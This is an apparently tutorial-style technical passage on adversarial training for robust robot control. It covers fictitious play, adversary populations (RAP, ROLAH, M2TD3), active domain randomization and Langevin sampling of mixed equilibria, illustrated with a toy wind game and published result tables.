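| Simultaneous | grows by 1% | 2.70 |
| Alternating | stays nearly constant | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extra-gradient | shrinks by about 1% | 0.37 |

These results assume exact gradients and a return that is linear in each player's number. A robot's return is nonlinear in the network's weights and subject to sampling noise, and gradient methods can also stop at points that are not equilibria. Gidel and colleagues found that extra-gradient steps and averaging improved image generators' scores on standard quality measures by 4–6%, but this is little evidence of how either method would perform on a robot.

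Averaging can also make the alternating method converge, even though the points themselves keep circling. The squared distance between the equilibrium and the average of all past points falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. Averaging doesn't work with simultaneous steps, because the average spirals outward too.

### Fictitious play

George Brown published a method in 1951 that builds the averaging into the training itself. In fictitious play, each side plays a best response to the mixture of everything the other side has played so far, with every past round counting equally. In the standard modern version both sides choose at once. (Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown updated the players' beliefs in a different order.)

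Here are the first six rounds of the wind game. Both sides break ties by choosing the option listed first in the payoff table, so both start with north.

| Round | Past winds (north, south) | Robot's choice | Past postures (lean north, lean south, brace) | Adversary's choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Lean north | 0, 0, 0 | North | 10 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | Lean north | 1, 0, 0 | South | 0 |
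| 3 | 1, 1 | Brace | 2, 0, 0 | South | 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | Lean south | 2, 0, 1 | South | 10 |
| 5 | 1, 3 | Lean south | 2, 1, 1 | South | 10 |
| 6 | 1, 4 | Lean south | 2, 2, 1 | North (tie) | 0 |

The robot first braces in round 3. It has met one wind from each side by then, so leaning either way would have averaged 5, while bracing earns 6. In round 4 it leans south, because two of the three past winds came from the south and leaning that way would have averaged 6.67. By round 100 it has braced 62 times and leaned north 17 times and south 21 times. A controller that picks its posture at random from this record at the start of each episode averages at least 5.42 in either wind, close to the game's value of 6.

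The latest policy can still be bad. In round 89 the robot leans south into a north wind and earns 0. While the robot braces, the record of leaning doesn't change, so the adversary keeps blowing from the same side. Eventually 60% of all past winds have come from that side, and leaning becomes worthwhile again. The runs of bracing get longer each time (3, 7, 14, 26 and then 44 rounds), but the robot always goes back to leaning. If an engineer stopped training in round 89 and deployed the current controller, a steady north wind would knock the robot over.

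### Why the average converges

To see why the averages improve anyway, keep two running totals. Let $U_t$ be the return that the best single posture would have earned against all $t$ past winds, and let $L_t$ be the return that all $t$ past postures would have earned against the most damaging single wind. The adversary's average play holds every controller to at most $U_t/t$, and the controller's average play guarantees at least $L_t/t$, so

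$$\frac{L_t}{t} \ \le\ v^* \ \le\ \frac{U_t}{t}$$

After six rounds of the wind game the totals are 26 and 40, which places the value between 4.33 and 6.67.

If both sides update continuously instead of in rounds, the robot always uses the posture that does best against the past winds, so $U$ grows at exactly the rate of the current return. The adversary always uses the wind that does most damage to the past postures, so $L$ grows at that rate too. The difference $U - L$ therefore stays constant, and the gap, which is that difference divided by $t$, shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Christopher Harris with proving this rate in 1998. The argument holds even if the current policies never settle.

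In separate rounds the difference can grow, because each side chooses before it sees the other's latest move. In the wind game it rises from 14 after six rounds to 58 after 100. The gap between the two bounds is this difference divided by the number of rounds, so it still falls, from 2.33 to 0.58.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this makes both players' averages approach the set of equilibria in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whatever rule breaks ties. The averages may not approach a single equilibrium. In the wind game, the adversary's average keeps drifting across the equilibrium range of 40% to 60% north winds. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that no tie-breaking rule can stop the drift in games with this structure. The robot's average does settle, because always bracing is its only equilibrium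 strategy.

### How slow fictitious play can be

Robinson's proof implies that, with $m$ policies on one side and $n$ on the other, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, up to a constant factor. For the wind game, this bound is $t^{-1/3}$. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a faster rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for every game, and the conjecture stood for more than fifty years.

*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved one version of the conjecture, but its example works only if every tie is broken in the most harmful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gave a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$, with no ties after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extended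 this to $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k \ge 2$, using games with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player. At $k = 8$, with 76 actions per player, halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds.

These matrices were designed to make convergence slow, and it may be much faster on a robot task. But even at Karlin's rate, cutting the gap to a tenth would take 100 times as many rounds, and in robust control each round means training a policy. Robinson's theorem also assumes exact best responses and a finite list of policies, and neither assumption holds when training neural networks.

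### Storing past adversaries

The simplest adversary population is a set of past adversaries. The training program saves a copy of the adversary's network at intervals, draws one at random for each episode, and trains the controller against it. Lanctot and colleagues describe alternating best responses and fictitious play as different weightings of the same stored policies. Alternating best responses puts all the weight on the newest policy, while fictitious play gives each of $K$ past policies a weight of $1/K$.

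In the wind game, a folder with one north wind and one south wind is enough to make bracing the best response. But if every entry in the folder has equal weight, a repeated wind counts more than once. Before round 6 the folder holds one north wind and four south winds, so a controller trained on it leans south, for an average of 8.

Robinson's theorem also requires the adversary to train against the controller's past policies. The strategy that converges is the whole collection of controllers, with one drawn for each episode. The theorem does not apply if an engineer stores only adversaries or deploys only the newest controller.

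Researchers who evolved competing populations of programs ran into the same difficulty decades ago. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes how a population could lose a trait that seemed useless at one stage and need it again later. The researchers evolving these populations also responded by keeping archives of earlier strategies.

### Evidence of cycling

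The strongest evidence for cycling is a mathematical result in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017), which covers a large family of learning rules in continuous time. Each player adds up what every action would have earned and gives higher-scoring actions more probability, while a penalty keeps the player from switching all at once to the highest-scoring one. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, then from almost every starting point the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often. The wind game without bracing has such an equilibrium, so these learners would never settle in it.

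When the robot can also brace, the same paper predicts that its probability of bracing would instead approach 1. No equilibrium of the full wind game uses the leaning postures, and in that case the learners' play converges to the actions that some equilibrium uses. Alternating best responses never find bracing in the same game, so whether training reaches it depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. The rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study score every action over all past play, much as fictitious play does. A robot controller trained by gradient steps against the newest adversary keeps no such record.

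In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) present experiments on self-play, in which a program trains against its current self. Self-play works if the game is transitive, meaning that a single skill rating decides who beats whom. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, gains against some opponents come with losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that every game in which both players have the same role is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic part. The theorem doesn't cover a disturbance game, because the robot and the wind have different roles.

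They compared training methods on two games about dividing limited resources, Colonel Blotto and a smooth relative called differentiable Lotto, giving each method the same number of best-response computations. The final program from self-play did worst in both games. Training against an equal mixture of all past programs, as in fictitious play, did far better. They then scored self-play by every program it had produced instead of only the last. It was still the worst in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed the equal mixture. So self-play had found useful strategies in Blotto, but its final program did not combine them. These scores measure the methods' strength but not the cycles themselves.

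None of these results comes from a control task. The proofs concern matrices and simple formulas, and the experiments use resource games, grid-world video games and image generators. The closest result from control is Tessler and colleagues' finding that giving the adversary more updates than the controller made performance worse. Cycling could explain this, but so could the two causes they suggest.

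A direct test is to save both players at regular intervals and run every saved controller against every saved adversary. If training is cycling, the return against a given old adversary should repeatedly fall and recover from older to newer controllers, as it does between 0 and 10 in the wind game. A controller that has only overfitted would do well against the saved adversaries and badly against one newly trained to beat it.

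## Training against a fixed number of adversaries at once

Storing past adversaries keeps old disturbances in training, but the stored copies no longer learn. Vinitsky and colleagues instead train several adversaries alongside the controller and draw one for each episode. They call the method RAP, short for "robustness via adversary populations". In the wind game, one north wind and one south wind would again be enough to make the robot brace.

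### The RAP algorithm

The designer picks the number of adversaries, $n$, in advance. The training program then works as follows:

1. Give the controller and each of the $n$ adversaries random starting weights.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one adversary, with probability $1/n$ for each, and run the controller against it until the episode ends.
3. Record the episode for both players, with reward $r_t$ for the controller and $-r_t$ for the adversary that played.
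4. After a batch of episodes, update the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy. The controller learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it played.
5. Return to step 2 until training ends.

In the experiments, each batch contained 100,000 simulated steps and training lasted 700 batches, or 70 million steps. These numbers were the same for every population size, so each adversary received about 33,000 steps per batch in a population of three and about 20,000 in a population of five. An adversary that topples the hopper early gets even fewer, because the fall ends the episode.

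The adversaries get no reward for differing from one another. Running several takes no longer than running one, because the computer can process their networks together.

### What the experiments compared

Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP in the action-noise game on simulated hopper, half-cheetah and four-legged ant robots. They trained controllers with zero, one, three or five adversaries, or with domain randomization, using ten random seeds for each condition.

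They then built a validation set by multiplying the mass of the torso and the friction of all surfaces by a grid of factors. Both factors ran from 0.7 to 1.3 for the hopper. For the other two robots, the mass factor ran from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction factor from 0.1 to 0.9. They used the average return on this grid to choose the learning rate and other settings. The return during training would have been a poor guide, because a controller can earn a high return simply by facing a weak adversary.

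The final comparison used eight holdout tests per robot. Each test applied the highest friction factor to some body parts, and sometimes the floor, and the lowest to everything else. Mass stayed at its normal value. Domain randomization had an advantage on the validation set because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction.

Because action noise probably can't reproduce these changes, the tests measure how well robustness carries over to disturbances outside the game.

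### Swapping adversaries between training runs

In a separate experiment, Vinitsky and colleagues ran the controller from each seed against the adversaries from every other seed, with 20 trials per pairing. Controllers trained against a single adversary did well against their own opponent but far worse against adversaries from other runs. Their high return at the end of training was therefore misleading, since a different adversary with the same limits could do much more damage.

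Controllers trained against three adversaries kept most of their return after the swap. This is good evidence that they overfit less, but weaker evidence that no adversary could exploit them. Each result averages over the three adversaries from a run, which can hide one that does serious damage, and none of the swapped adversaries had trained against the controller it faced. Vinitsky and colleagues also acknowledge that the adversaries in a population may simply be weaker, but they cite the better returns under changed physics as a sign that the improvement is real.

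*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for training teams of agents still often overfit to the disturbances used in training.

### Returns under changed physics

The table gives average returns over ten seeds.

| Robot and test set | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
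|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, holdout | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, holdout | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, holdout | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The hopper shows the largest gain. On its holdout tests, three adversaries gave 75% more return than one and nearly matched domain randomization. But this average combines two very different groups of tests:

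| Hopper holdout tests | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tests A, B, D, F and G | 420 | 1,166 | 2,192 | 2,148 | 1,608 |
| Average over tests C, E and H | 557 | 497 | 603 | 590 | 1,683 |

On five tests, controllers trained against the population got nearly twice the return of those trained against a single adversary and clearly beat those trained with domain randomization. On the other three, using a population gained almost nothing, and its controllers did little better than those trained without an adversary. Domain randomization produced about the same return in both groups of tests, so an engineer who cares about the worst case would choose it for the hopper.

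On the half-cheetah, training against five adversaries beat training against one on all eight holdout tests, by 13% on average. The returns also varied more, with standard deviations of roughly 800 to 1,250 on individual tests, compared with 260 to 730 for a single adversary. Domain randomization did badly because of its friction range, as described earlier.

The gain nearly vanishes on the ant. On the holdout tests, training against three adversaries gave a 2% higher return than training against one, and training against five gave a slightly lower return than training against one. With three adversaries, the average return rose from about 5,555 to 5,770 on four of the tests and fell from 850 to about 770 on the other four, where every method did badly. Differences this small could also come from the settings, which Vinitsky and colleagues chose separately for each number of adversaries using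 a single seed.

A single adversary helped less in the RAP experiments than in earlier work. It nearly doubled the hopper's holdout return but slightly lowered its validation return. Pinto and colleagues had trained 50 controllers per task and found that a single adversary raised the average return on four simulated robots, even in tests without disturbances. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversaries helped more because a designer had chosen where on the body they pushed.

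### The effect of population size

Vinitsky and colleagues trained the hopper against populations of up to eleven adversaries, the most that fit in memory. The holdout return rose until there were three adversaries and then generally declined. They had predicted diminishing returns, because a larger population leaves each adversary with less data. With eleven adversaries, each gets about 9,000 steps per batch. The controller may then spend much of its training against poorly trained opponents and learn to exploit their mistakes.

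The experiment does not confirm this explanation because it did not vary the amount of data separately from the number of adversaries. A direct test would give each adversary the same number of steps at every population size. If the decline disappeared, lack of data would be the likely cause.

*DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning in competitive continuous-control tasks, lists the same drawback of population methods, along with the computation they require and their sensitivity to how the adversaries are tuned. It also describes Adversarially Robust Control, a method for autonomous driving that trains against an ensemble of adversaries. This method also penalizes departures from behaviour learned by imitation, so it does not rely only on the number of adversaries to prevent overfitting.

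### The exact worst case is the same for any number of adversaries

If training could always find the most damaging adversary, a population would add nothing. For a fixed controller $\theta$, the lowest return that $n$ adversaries can cause is

$$\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\ \min_{i}\ h(\theta,\omega_i) \;=\; \min_{\omega}\ h(\theta,\omega)$$

The worst member of a population is one adversary, so it can't do more damage than the most damaging adversary possible. The population can include that adversary, so its worst member can do just as much damage. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) prove this as a lemma in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*.

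RAP scores the controller by its average return over the population instead of its lowest, but mixing gains the adversaries nothing against a fixed controller, so the result is the same:

$$\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\theta,\omega_i) \;=\; \min_{\omega}\ h(\theta,\omega)$$

Because the adversaries could all be copies of the most damaging one, the best controller against the exact minimum is the same for one adversary as for three or eleven. Any benefit of a larger population therefore has to come from how training proceeds, as Dong and colleagues also conclude.

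Training against several adversaries could help for two reasons. First, gradient descent may leave a single adversary at a local optimum, where no small change to its disturbance does more damage but a very different disturbance would. If several adversaries start from different points, at least one is more likely to find a more damaging disturbance. Second, the controller learns from the current adversaries, before they can respond to its next change. A population can expose it to several disturbances during one update, whereas a single adversary may expose it to only one.

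Weaker opponents may also make training easier. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that adversarial training tends to produce more robust policies with lower returns, and attributes the lower returns to the strongest adversaries, which make good policies harder to find. A population that still includes some weak adversaries might partly avoid this difficulty. If so, RAP would help for a reason unrelated to mixed equilibria.

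### The population as a mixed strategy with equal weights

Drawing one of $n$ adversaries at random is a mixed strategy that gives each one probability $1/n$. This restriction matters in the wind game, where the north wind must have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 in equilibrium, but $n$ adversaries can only produce multiples of $1/n$. The table uses the most even split possible for each population size.

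| Adversaries | Most even split | Controller's best response | Average return | Return in the less frequent wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:0 | Lean | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1:1 | Brace | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2:1 | Lean | 6.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 2:2 | Brace | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3:2 | Lean or brace (tie) | 6 | 0 or 6 |
| 7 | 4:3 | Brace | 6 | 6 |

(For a single adversary, the last column gives the return in the wind that never blew during training.)

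An equilibrium is possible with two adversaries but not with three. With three, one direction has a probability of at least two thirds, so the controller does best by leaning that way. The adversaries using that direction then do more damage by switching, which changes the split again.

If bracing earned 5.5 instead of 6, the north wind would need a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. An even number of adversaries could still split equally, but any odd number below eleven would fail. These figures show that adding an adversary can make an equal-weight mixture worse. Methods that grow a population by best responses avoid this problem by solving a payoff table for unequal weights. A real robot faces many more than two disturbances, so the figures don't predict the best population size for the hopper.

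Training may also fail to reach the even split when one exists. The population works only if its members don't all converge on the same best response. If two adversaries both start in the north and learn equally well, they switch sides together, and training cycles as it does with a single adversary. Even if they end up on opposite sides, they have no incentive to stay there, because a bracing robot earns 6 in either wind.

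### Training on the worst few adversaries

Dong and colleagues' method, ROLAH, keeps a "herd" of $m$ adversaries but trains the controller against only the $k$ that currently reduce its performance most. They used $m = 10$ and $k = 3$, with adversaries that apply forces to the robot's body.

Each iteration first runs the controller against all ten adversaries to estimate its return against each. The program updates only the three adversaries against which the controller's return is lowest. It then runs all ten again, reselects the three worst, and updates the controller on episodes against those three. Setting $k = 1$ trains the controller against only the worst adversary, while $k = m$ averages over all of them, as RAP does.

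This selection can correct a bad split. Suppose the wind game has two north adversaries and one south adversary, and score each posture by its average return against its own $k$ worst adversaries:

| Controller's posture | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 0 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Lean south | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Brace | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Bracing is the best choice for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, even though the population is uneven. But ROLAH selects the worst adversaries for the current controller, then updates the controller against them. With $k = 1$, a robot that leans north would train only against the south wind, and a large update would make it lean south. Limiting this oscillation requires small updates or a new selection before each update.

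Dong and colleagues also present worst-$k$ averaging as a remedy for the excessive pessimism that loose limits on the adversary can cause, since averaging an implausible disturbance with two others should reduce its influence. Averaging can reduce pessimism only while the adversaries remain different from each other or imperfectly trained. The paper's lemma extends to the averaged objective, because the three worst members of the herd can all be copies of the most damaging adversary, and their average is then exactly the worst case.

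In a later paper from the same group, *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) return to this problem and describe two opposing errors. A controller looks safer than it is when training misses the worst adversary, and it becomes too cautious when the set of adversaries includes implausible ones. They observe that the errors do not cancel out.

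### ROLAH compared with RAP

Dong and colleagues tested the finished controllers in the 2023 paper by holding each one fixed and training new adversaries to minimise its return, using ten random seeds. This comes much closer to measuring exploitability than swapping existing adversaries does. They ran the whole comparison twice, once with PPO and once with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that also limits the size of each update. The table gives the normalised return against these new adversaries, where higher is better.

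| Robot and learning algorithm | One adversary | RAP, ten adversaries | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

ROLAH beats RAP in every row, often by a wide margin. The half-cheetah result with PPO is less certain, because the reported spreads (0.43 for ROLAH and 0.39 for RAP) are larger than the difference between the two methods. On the hopper with PPO, a single adversary did as well as ROLAH, and RAP did much worse than either. Vinitsky and colleagues had found RAP's largest gain over a single adversary with this same robot and learning algorithm.

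Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Dong and colleagues' version of RAP used forces instead of action noise and had ten adversaries, although Vinitsky and colleagues had seen returns on the hopper decline with more than three. It also used much smaller batches of 4,000 steps. If ten adversaries shared such a batch, each would learn from about 400 steps per update, compared with 20,000 to 33,000 in the original experiments. There is a similar doubt about the walker results. With TRPO and no disturbance, RAP scored only 0.43, compared with 0.85 for the controller trained without an adversary, so the RAP controller had not learned to walk well in the first place.

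ROLAH also has to rank its adversaries twice per iteration, which requires additional episodes, so running both methods for the same number of iterations does not give them the same amount of simulation. A fairer comparison would use RAP with three or five adversaries and give both methods the same number of simulated steps.

Newer work also tests against unseen adversaries. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reports that its method beat all of its baselines on four simulated tasks against adversaries stronger than any used in training.

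### How many adversaries the theory requires

Dong and colleagues prove two theorems about approximating the worst case with a fixed set of adversaries. In the first, the distance between two adversaries is the largest difference in the returns they cause, over all controllers. The construction starts with one adversary and keeps adding another that is more than $\epsilon$ away from all those already chosen, until no such adversary remains. Every adversary is then within $\epsilon$ of a chosen one, so for any controller, the worst chosen adversary comes within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case.

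That part of the theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the set must be. By the theorem, the set contains *at least* $r_{\max}/\epsilon$ adversaries, where $r_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the distance between any two. Dong and colleagues take this to show that a number proportional to $1/\epsilon$ is enough, but a lower bound can't show that.

The estimate can be far too low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible controllers, each with a different weak spot, and 1,000 adversaries, one attacking each spot. The return is 0 if the adversary hits the controller's weak spot and 1 otherwise. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives 2. But all 1,000 adversaries are necessary, because leaving one out makes the controller with that weak spot appear to always get a return of 1. The number of adversaries needed depends on how many different ways controllers can fail, not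 just on precision.

The lower bound can fail too. Suppose the adversaries' distances match those between points on a line from 0 to 10, and $\epsilon = 1$. The points 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are more than 1 apart, and every other point on the line is within 1 of one of them. Five adversaries are enough here, although the theorem requires at least ten.

The second theorem draws the adversaries at random and considers one fixed controller. Let $p$ be the probability that a random adversary comes within $\epsilon$ of the worst case. All $m$ draws miss with probability $(1-p)^m$, so to keep the chance of failure below $\delta$ the designer needs

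$$m \ \ge\ \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, 29 adversaries are enough. But the theorem assumes that $p$, the share of random draws that land near the worst adversary, is substantial and shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. This is reasonable if the adversary has one parameter, but with more parameters the share usually shrinks much faster.

Suppose each parameter is a random number between 0 and 1 and has to land within 0.1 of its worst value, which is not near either end. A single parameter lands that close with probability 0.2, so 14 draws are enough. Ten parameters all land that close with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, so about 29 million draws are needed. Dong and colleagues' networks have three layers of 256 neurons, with more than 130,000 weights. Many settings of those weights may produce similar behaviour, so the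 true probability could be much higher than this calculation suggests, but the theorem assumes a favourable value instead of deriving one.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could rarely build the set in the first theorem or estimate the quantities in the second, so they let the adversaries learn. As a result, neither theorem, as stated, covers the algorithm in their experiments.

### Keeping the adversaries different

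An experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that too much training can harm a population. They compared the standard version of ROLAH, which updates only the three worst adversaries, with a version that updates all ten. On the hopper, updating all ten lowered the return against newly trained adversaries from 0.84 to 0.63. One plausible reason is that ten adversaries learning against the same controller become alike, while those left unchanged preserve other kinds of disturbance. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure how different the adversaries were.

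*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M2TD3, a method that actively replaces adversaries. M2TD3 searches for the worst physical parameters, such as the mass of a pole, and holds them constant during each episode. It keeps several candidates for the worst setting and trains the controller against the one with the lowest estimated return. It updates only that candidate, in the direction that lowers the estimated return further.

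Tanabe and colleagues give two reasons for having several candidates. A single candidate can get stuck at a local optimum, leaving the controller robust only to similar settings. The best controller may also have several worst settings, so a small change in the controller changes which one does the most damage. In the wind game, for example, a bracing robot that tilts slightly north is more vulnerable to the south wind, and vice versa, so a single candidate would have to keep switching between the two winds. As with ROLAH, the additional candidates do not change which controller is best.

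To keep the candidates useful, the program replaces a candidate with a random setting if the candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst of the group. Tanabe and colleagues tested both replacement rules on the task of balancing a pole of unknown mass on a cart. The figures after ± are standard errors over ten training runs.

| Version of M2TD3 | Worst-case return | Average return |
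|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 577 ± 129 | 810 ± 90 |
| Five candidates | 822 ± 113 | 966 ± 25 |
| Ten candidates | 907 ± 89 | 989 ± 11 |
| Five, without replacing those too close together | 907 ± 88 | 908 ± 88 |
| Five, without replacing those rarely the worst | 541 ± 145 | 690 ± 125 |

Five candidates gave a better worst-case return than one only when the program replaced those that were rarely the worst. The distance rule made no clear difference, and neither did increasing the number of candidates from five to ten. On this task, finding new and damaging settings therefore mattered more than the size of the population. But only one physical parameter varied, so the result may not hold for neural-network adversaries.

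M2TD3 had a better worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 of 19 simulated tasks. It did worse on both tasks designed with a narrow range of parameters. On the narrow-range half-cheetah task, for example, its worst-case return was 5,270, compared with 6,760 for domain randomization. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that worst-case training had settled on a poor controller. When the return hardly varies across the range, training for the average can also produce a better worst case.

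Another way to keep a population diverse is to push its members apart. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, use 10 or 15 small policies, called particles, that propose settings for the simulator. With $\omega_i$ for a particle's weights and $J$ for its expected reward, each update is

$$\omega_i \leftarrow \omega_i + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[K(\omega_j,\omega_i)\,\nabla_{\omega_j} J(\omega_j) + \tau\,\nabla_{\omega_j} K(\omega_j,\omega_i)\Big]$$

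Here $\eta$ is the step size and $N$ is the number of particles. The function $K$ is large when two particles are similar and close to zero when they are very different. The first term moves a particle towards higher reward, using what similar particles have learned. The second term pushes similar particles apart, and $\tau$ sets how strongly. RAP has no equivalent of the second term.

A separate network, the discriminator, classifies whether a run came from the altered simulator or the standard one, and a particle earns more reward when the discriminator can easily tell the two apart. This reward favours settings that change the controller's behaviour, whether or not they lower its return, so the particles are not adversaries in the zero-sum sense. Once the controller learns to handle a setting, its behaviour looks normal again and the reward for proposing that setting falls.

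In a simulated moon landing, the particles first proposed engine strengths from the whole permitted range, then concentrated on those the controller handled badly, ending with the weakest engines, which were the hardest. The controller learned to land with weak engines, while one trained with uniform randomization did not. In their first experiments, Mehta and colleagues had used a wider range that included engines too weak for a safe landing. The particles concentrated on those nearly impossible cases, and the controller's behaviour degenerated. Repulsion between the particles did not prevent this, and the researchers had to narrow the range.

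Vinitsky and colleagues left tests on physical robots to future work, but Mehta and colleagues transferred controllers from the simulator to a small robot arm without further training. They tested five controllers per method, with 25 random goals for each, and varied the strength of the motors in a reaching task and the friction of a puck in a pushing task. Overall, controllers trained with the particles did as well as or better than those trained with uniform domain randomization, and their results varied less from run to run. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several particles instead of one.

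## Sampling controllers and adversaries with Langevin dynamics

RAP and ROLAH represent the adversary's mixed strategy with a handful of networks, and the designer has to choose how many. Another approach treats each player's mixed strategy as a smooth probability distribution over all possible network weights and samples weights from it during training. Sampling takes little computation because each draw needs only ordinary gradient steps with random noise added. Kamalaruban and colleagues applied this approach to robust control and called it MixedNE-LD, short for "mixed Nash equilibrium via Langevin dynamics".

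Two of them had already helped develop the method for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. That earlier paper, *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018), starts from an algorithm with a convergence proof and simplifies it enough for a computer to run.

### Updating a distribution

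The starting point is entropic mirror descent, a rule for adjusting a mixed strategy gradually. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of every policy by an exponential factor that reflects how well the policy would have done, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the wind game, suppose the adversary gives each wind a probability of 50% and the robot leans north, for a return of 10 in a north wind and 0 in a south wind. With a learning rate of 0.1, the adversary multiplies the north wind's probability by $e^{-1}$ and leaves the south wind's unchanged. After rescaling, the north wind has a probability of 27%, whereas an exact best response would have cut it to zero.

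The same rule works for distributions over network weights. With $p_t$ for the distribution over controllers in round $t$, $q_t$ for the distribution over adversaries and $\lambda$ for the learning rate, the updates are

$$p_{t+1}(\theta) \propto p_t(\theta)\, e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q_t}[h(\theta,\omega)]}, \qquad q_{t+1}(\omega) \propto q_t(\omega)\, e^{-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_t}[h(\theta,\omega)]}$$

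where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling". If both distributions start out uniform, applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$p_{t+1}(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q_s}[h(\theta,\omega)]\Big)$$

and the same for the adversary with a minus sign. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a controller whose total return against all past adversaries is 30 higher than another's is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely. Fictitious play uses the same kind of running total but puts all the probability on the policy with the highest one. Mirror descent spreads the probability out, and the distribution narrows as the totals grow.

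The current distributions can still cycle. This rule is a discrete version of one for which Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved cycling. The averages over all rounds do converge, and Hsieh and colleagues prove that the error of these averages after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, as it does in games with finitely many policies. A variant called mirror-prox, which looks ahead like the extra-gradient method, improves this to $1/T$ if the players know their expected returns exactly, but not if they have only noisy estimates.

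They define the error as the difference between the expected return and the value of the game, which is a weak test for a controller. A robot that always leans north gets an average of 6 when 60% of the winds come from the north. This equals the value of the wind game, so the error is zero even though the robot is as exploitable as it can be. The method does not have this weakness, because the usual analysis of mirror descent also limits how exploitable the averages are.

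The constant in the bound is a more serious difficulty. It contains the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the starting distribution, which measures how far the probability has to move. If the equilibrium puts all its probability on three policies, the relative entropy is infinite, because a smooth starting distribution gives any single policy zero probability. Aiming for a slightly blurred equilibrium makes the constant finite, but it then grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

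### From distributions to noisy gradient steps

No computer can store a probability for every setting of several thousand weights, so the practical method draws samples. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. For a controller facing a fixed opponent, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta h + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\epsilon\,\xi$$

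where $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ sets the noise level and $\xi$ is a fresh draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 for every weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards higher return while the noise scatters them. After many small steps, the weights behave like random draws from a distribution proportional to $e^{h/\epsilon^2}$.

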